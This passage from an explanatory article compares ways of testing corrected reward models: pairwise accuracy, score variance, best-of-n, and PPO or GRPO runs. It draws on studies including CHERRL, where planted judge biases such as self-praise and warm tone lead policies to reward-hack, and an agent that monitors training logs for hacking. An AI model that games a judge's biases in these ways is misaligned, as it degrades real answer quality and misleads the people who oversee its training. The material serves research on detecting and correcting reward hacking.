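where Q is the average true quality of a policy's answers. Q_true belongs to the policy optimised with the true measure. A value of 1 means that the substitute worked just as well, and a negative value means that it made the policy worse.

Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, though these correlations aren't negligible. Reward models with almost the same accuracy sometimes produced policies of very different quality. True quality hardly fell as optimisation increased in some combinations, but clearly declined in others with similar accuracy.

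This experiment may overstate how well accuracy predicts the trained policy when the reward model is biased. Flipping labels at random adds noise, whereas a length bias pushes the errors in one direction. The ten reward models also shared a base model and data, so they differed in fewer ways than the ones a developer might choose between.

### Which test pairs predict best

The correlations depended on which answers the test pairs compared. The most predictive pairs for best-of-n compared a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO compared a very good answer with a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further towards high-quality answers, so the reward model must still be able to tell good answers apart. This is a reason to doubt tests in which the biased alternative is obviously bad, such as the PreferenceHack answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote without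 any useful information. A reward model can pass those tests without being able to rank the answers that a well-trained policy would write.

The subject of the prompts also mattered, though less predictably. Accuracy on maths prompts correlated with maths results at 0.61 for best-of-n, but only 0.15 for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training.

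Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. With the number of human comparisons fixed, more answers per prompt helped for best-of-n but made no significant difference for PPO. A better sampling scheme can therefore improve the test, but evaluators still need to examine a policy.

### An accurate model can teach slowly

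A reward model can also be accurate and safe but give the policy very little training signal. For example, it may rank the policy's likely answers perfectly but score them all between 0.50 and 0.51.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem. Let V be the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the starting policy's answers to one prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a chosen amount is at least

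C · V^(−1/3).

The constant C depends on the size of the desired gain, the drift penalty, the maximum answer length and how the policy's outputs respond to its parameters. Cutting V to an eighth doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score. It guarantees slow progress when variance is low, but doesn't guarantee fast progress when variance is high.

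A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which true quality rises arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises quickly. The accurate model gives all the likely answers nearly the same score, while the inaccurate one ranks most answers wrongly but scores a single good answer far above the rest. This result uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and both theorems assume exact gradients and very small training steps.

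Razin and colleagues then tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then put all the scores on a common scale. The table shows four of the six models.

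| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect models worked better than training on ArmoRM's ordinary scores. With longer training, though, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall as the policy began to exploit them.

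After one pass, the rise in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers, and 0.94 with a measure that averages variance and accuracy. The negative correlation is not good evidence that accuracy does harm, because the comparison covers only a handful of reward models, one of them built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which models are included.

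The model in the table's third row is more relevant to practice. Of the five trained models, it was the most accurate on the dataset's answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues report that models like this train policies poorly and tend to cause reward hacking, but Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own answers. The difference probably comes from how the two groups made their reward models. Adding noise to labels should lower accuracy on both kinds of answer, while training on different kinds of answer makes the two accuracies diverge.

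High variance can also be misleading. In another experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B gave the most widely spread scores for every starting policy. Policies trained on it gained the most reward but not the most true quality, because its rankings were inaccurate. The best of the four models also changed with the starting policy.

### RewardBench 2 and the choice of reward model

In the largest of these comparisons, accuracy was a better predictor, at least for best-of-n. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) evaluated 113 reward models on a benchmark in which most tasks require picking one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. They then used each reward model to choose the best of 16 answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark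 scores and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

A strong correlation makes sense because best-of-n uses only how the answers rank. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. But the 113 models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain than among several good models. Also, 16 samples are too few to expose rare exploits. In the opening example, the exploitable model was still ahead at 16 samples.

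Malik and colleagues also used PPO to train policies with 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 points on nine tasks. Reward models with low benchmark accuracy tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones, close to the 60.3 points of a policy trained on preference pairs without a reward model.

Whether the reward model suited the policy did make a difference. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, even though both descended from Llama 3.1 8B. They also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Some of the reward models that scored highest on the benchmark hardly helped the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient, and recommend copying a top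 model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

This is a reason to correct an existing reward model rather than replace it. Developers who replace a biased reward model with a more accurate one from elsewhere may lose more from the mismatch than they gain from the higher accuracy. Editing the current model keeps its base model and most of what it learned.

Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs, so a policy that improved at first and then started reward hacking would still look good.

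### How a correction changes the spread of scores

An adaptation method can change the gaps between scores as well as their order. When Fein and colleagues removed several bias directions at once, the average gap between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 fell from 3.65 to 2.95 points for one of the Skywork models. Accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points on any of the three Skywork models they edited. They interpret the smaller gap as a sign that the edit removed misleading signals. This is plausible, but they didn't run reinforcement learning to see how the smaller gap affects training.

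A smaller spread is what a successful correction should produce. With r = q + b·φ, and if quality and the feature are unrelated across the policy's answers, the variance of the scores is

Var(r) = Var(q) + b² · Var(φ).

Setting b to zero removes the second term and so lowers the total variance, but that term was only teaching the policy to use the feature. The correction does harm if it also makes the model less sensitive to q, which a developer can't detect from the total variance or the accuracy. A developer can test for this by comparing the scores of right and wrong answers in the same style, before and after the correction. If the average gap between them shrinks relative to the noise in the scores, the model has lost some of its signal about quality.

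The "Ties" part of RewardBench 2 runs a related test on questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks whether the gap in scores between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that scores "red" far above "green" has plenty of variance in its scores, but it would teach the policy an arbitrary preference.

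### Why the scale matters

Shrinking all the scores leaves accuracy unchanged but acts like raising β, which can make a correction look better than it is.

Suppose the starting policy pads 10% of its answers, the reward model gives padded answers an extra 0.5 points, and β is 0.25. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of padding by e², about 7.4, so the policy pads 45% of its answers. If a correction only halves every score, training multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, and the policy pads 23%. Pairwise accuracy hasn't changed, and the bias is just as strong relative to everything else the model rewards. The trained policy looks much less biased because training has moved it less, which also means it has learned less of what the reward model gets right.

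Developers can avoid this mistake by putting the original and corrected scores on the same scale before training, a common precaution that Razin and colleagues also took. They can also compare policies that have drifted equally far from the starting policy. Some training algorithms, such as the standard form of GRPO, remove part of the problem. GRPO divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which cancels any uniform rescaling. This division doesn't cancel a correction that brings some scores closer together than others.

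### Planting a known bias

Knowing how a real bias affects training is difficult because nobody can observe true quality directly, and a judge usually has several biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this with CHERRL, an environment in which they plant one bias at a time. A language model judges each answer against written criteria, and a second judge adds a bonus if it finds the chosen feature:

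reward = clean score + 0.5 · b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Because the environment records both parts, the researchers can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus instead of improving its answers.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions (VerInstruct) and answering health questions (HealthBench). The four planted biases favoured particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a rigid format. The researchers counted hacking as having begun when the gap between the reward and the clean score had passed a threshold and the favoured feature had become common among top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often.

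| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Warm tone | Not reported | No hacking seen |
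| HealthBench | Rigid format | Not reported | No hacking seen |

Pairwise accuracy measures how much a reward model overrates a feature, but not how readily the policy will find it. The bonus was always 0.5 points, so a test on pairs with similar differences in quality would give nearly the same accuracy for all eight combinations. Yet the policy exploited one bias by step 68, took almost 480 steps to exploit another, and never exploited two of them during the experiment.

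Wang and colleagues suggest that biases are easier to find when the feature already accompanies good answers. The odds ratio compares how common the feature is in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, and a value below 1 means that successful answers have it less often. The table fits their explanation, but it covers only six runs. When they repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the format bias had the higher odds ratio both times and still took longer to appear than the word bias, so the ratio is at most a useful clue.

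These repeated runs also indicate what a partial correction might achieve. On HealthBench, hacking through particular words began at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 133 with 0.3. With the bias cut by 70%, the policy still took less than twice as long to start exploiting it. Even with the smallest bonus, hacking then spread from 20% to 60% of answers in about 30 steps. A developer who removes most of a bias and then trains for only 100 steps could wrongly conclude that the correction had worked.

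Hacking also damaged the policies' real abilities. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, the starting policy scored 31.7. Training on VerInstruct with the clean judge raised this to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the policy trained to use particular words scored 44.4, above the starting policy's 42.8 but below the 47.4 from clean training, so comparing it only with the starting policy would have hidden the damage.

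CHERRL is a limited model of real training. Its bonus is either present or absent, which makes it simpler than most natural biases, and its policy is small. Its "clean" judge may also have biases, although on a scale from 0 to 1 its scores differed from those of two of the researchers by only 0.095 on average.

### Testing the policy itself

Best-of-n is the easiest way to see how a correction affects the answers that optimisation selects. A developer can sample 256 answers per prompt once, score them with both the original and the corrected reward model, and use the same samples to get results for n = 4, 16, 64 and 256. If answer quality rises and then falls as n increases, this suggests that the highest scores belong to bad answers, as in the opening example. A test at a single n, such as the best-of-64 test that Fein and colleagues ran on their edited models, can miss this.

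A formula that Wen and colleagues use also makes these results comparable with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n moves the distribution of answers away from the starting policy by a KL divergence of

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.8 for 16 samples, 3.2 for 64 and 4.5 for 256. A reinforcement learning run that has drifted much further than 4.5 has left the range that best-of-256 covers. Best-of-n also can't show whether a reward model teaches slowly, because it ignores the size of the differences between scores.

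Both of these questions require reinforcement learning runs. The same training procedure should be run once with the original reward model and once with the corrected one, on the same scale. Since the best reward model depends on the policy, the comparison should cover at least two starting policies, preferably including one from a different line of models. Run length also matters, since a 100-step run would have caught only two of the six cases of hacking in CHERRL.

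The evaluator used to test the policy must not share the reward model's bias. After training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bias, the policy scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, while the cleanly trained policy scored 8.5. On IFBench, the biased policy scored 23.7 and the clean one 33.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favoured the same habits that the planted bias had rewarded. Unit tests, checkable instructions and maths problems with known answers avoid this problem, and human readers can judge a sample of the remaining answers. The developer should also measure the biased feature directly, for example by counting words or lists, because a correction aimed at padding should change how much the policy pads.

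Counting a feature only works if someone has thought to look for it, so Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs and looks for suspicious changes in the answers between earlier and later steps. The agent had access to the reward but not to the clean score or the name of the planted bias. Its best version placed the start of hacking within the reference range in four of six runs and at most six steps early in the other two, at a cost of about five cents a run. A simpler monitor that judged each sampled step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

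### What the tests cost

The training experiments for CHERRL took about 2,000 hours on H100 GPUs. They included at least 14 runs with a four-billion-parameter policy, so each run averaged at most about 140 hours. At that rate, comparing two reward models on two starting policies, with three runs of each combination, would take 12 runs and up to about 1,700 hours. Larger policies would take longer.

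Best-of-n takes much less compute because it needs no training. For 200 prompts, a developer would generate 51,200 answers, and both reward models could score all of them. An independent evaluator would only have to judge the selected answers, at most 1,600 for four values of n and two reward models.

Pairwise accuracy takes even less compute to measure, because the answers already exist. It is therefore practical to compare dozens of correction strengths or sets of examples, which would take too much compute with reinforcement learning. In RewardBench 2, reward models with low accuracy tended to produce worse policies, which supports using pairwise accuracy to reject poor candidates. The results don't support using small differences in accuracy to choose between good ones.

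Accuracy also helps locate a fault. Wen and colleagues point out that you can't tell from a bad policy alone whether the reward model or the training procedure caused the problem. If a corrected reward model ranks the fixed pairs correctly and the policy still pads its answers, the next pairs to test should come from that policy.
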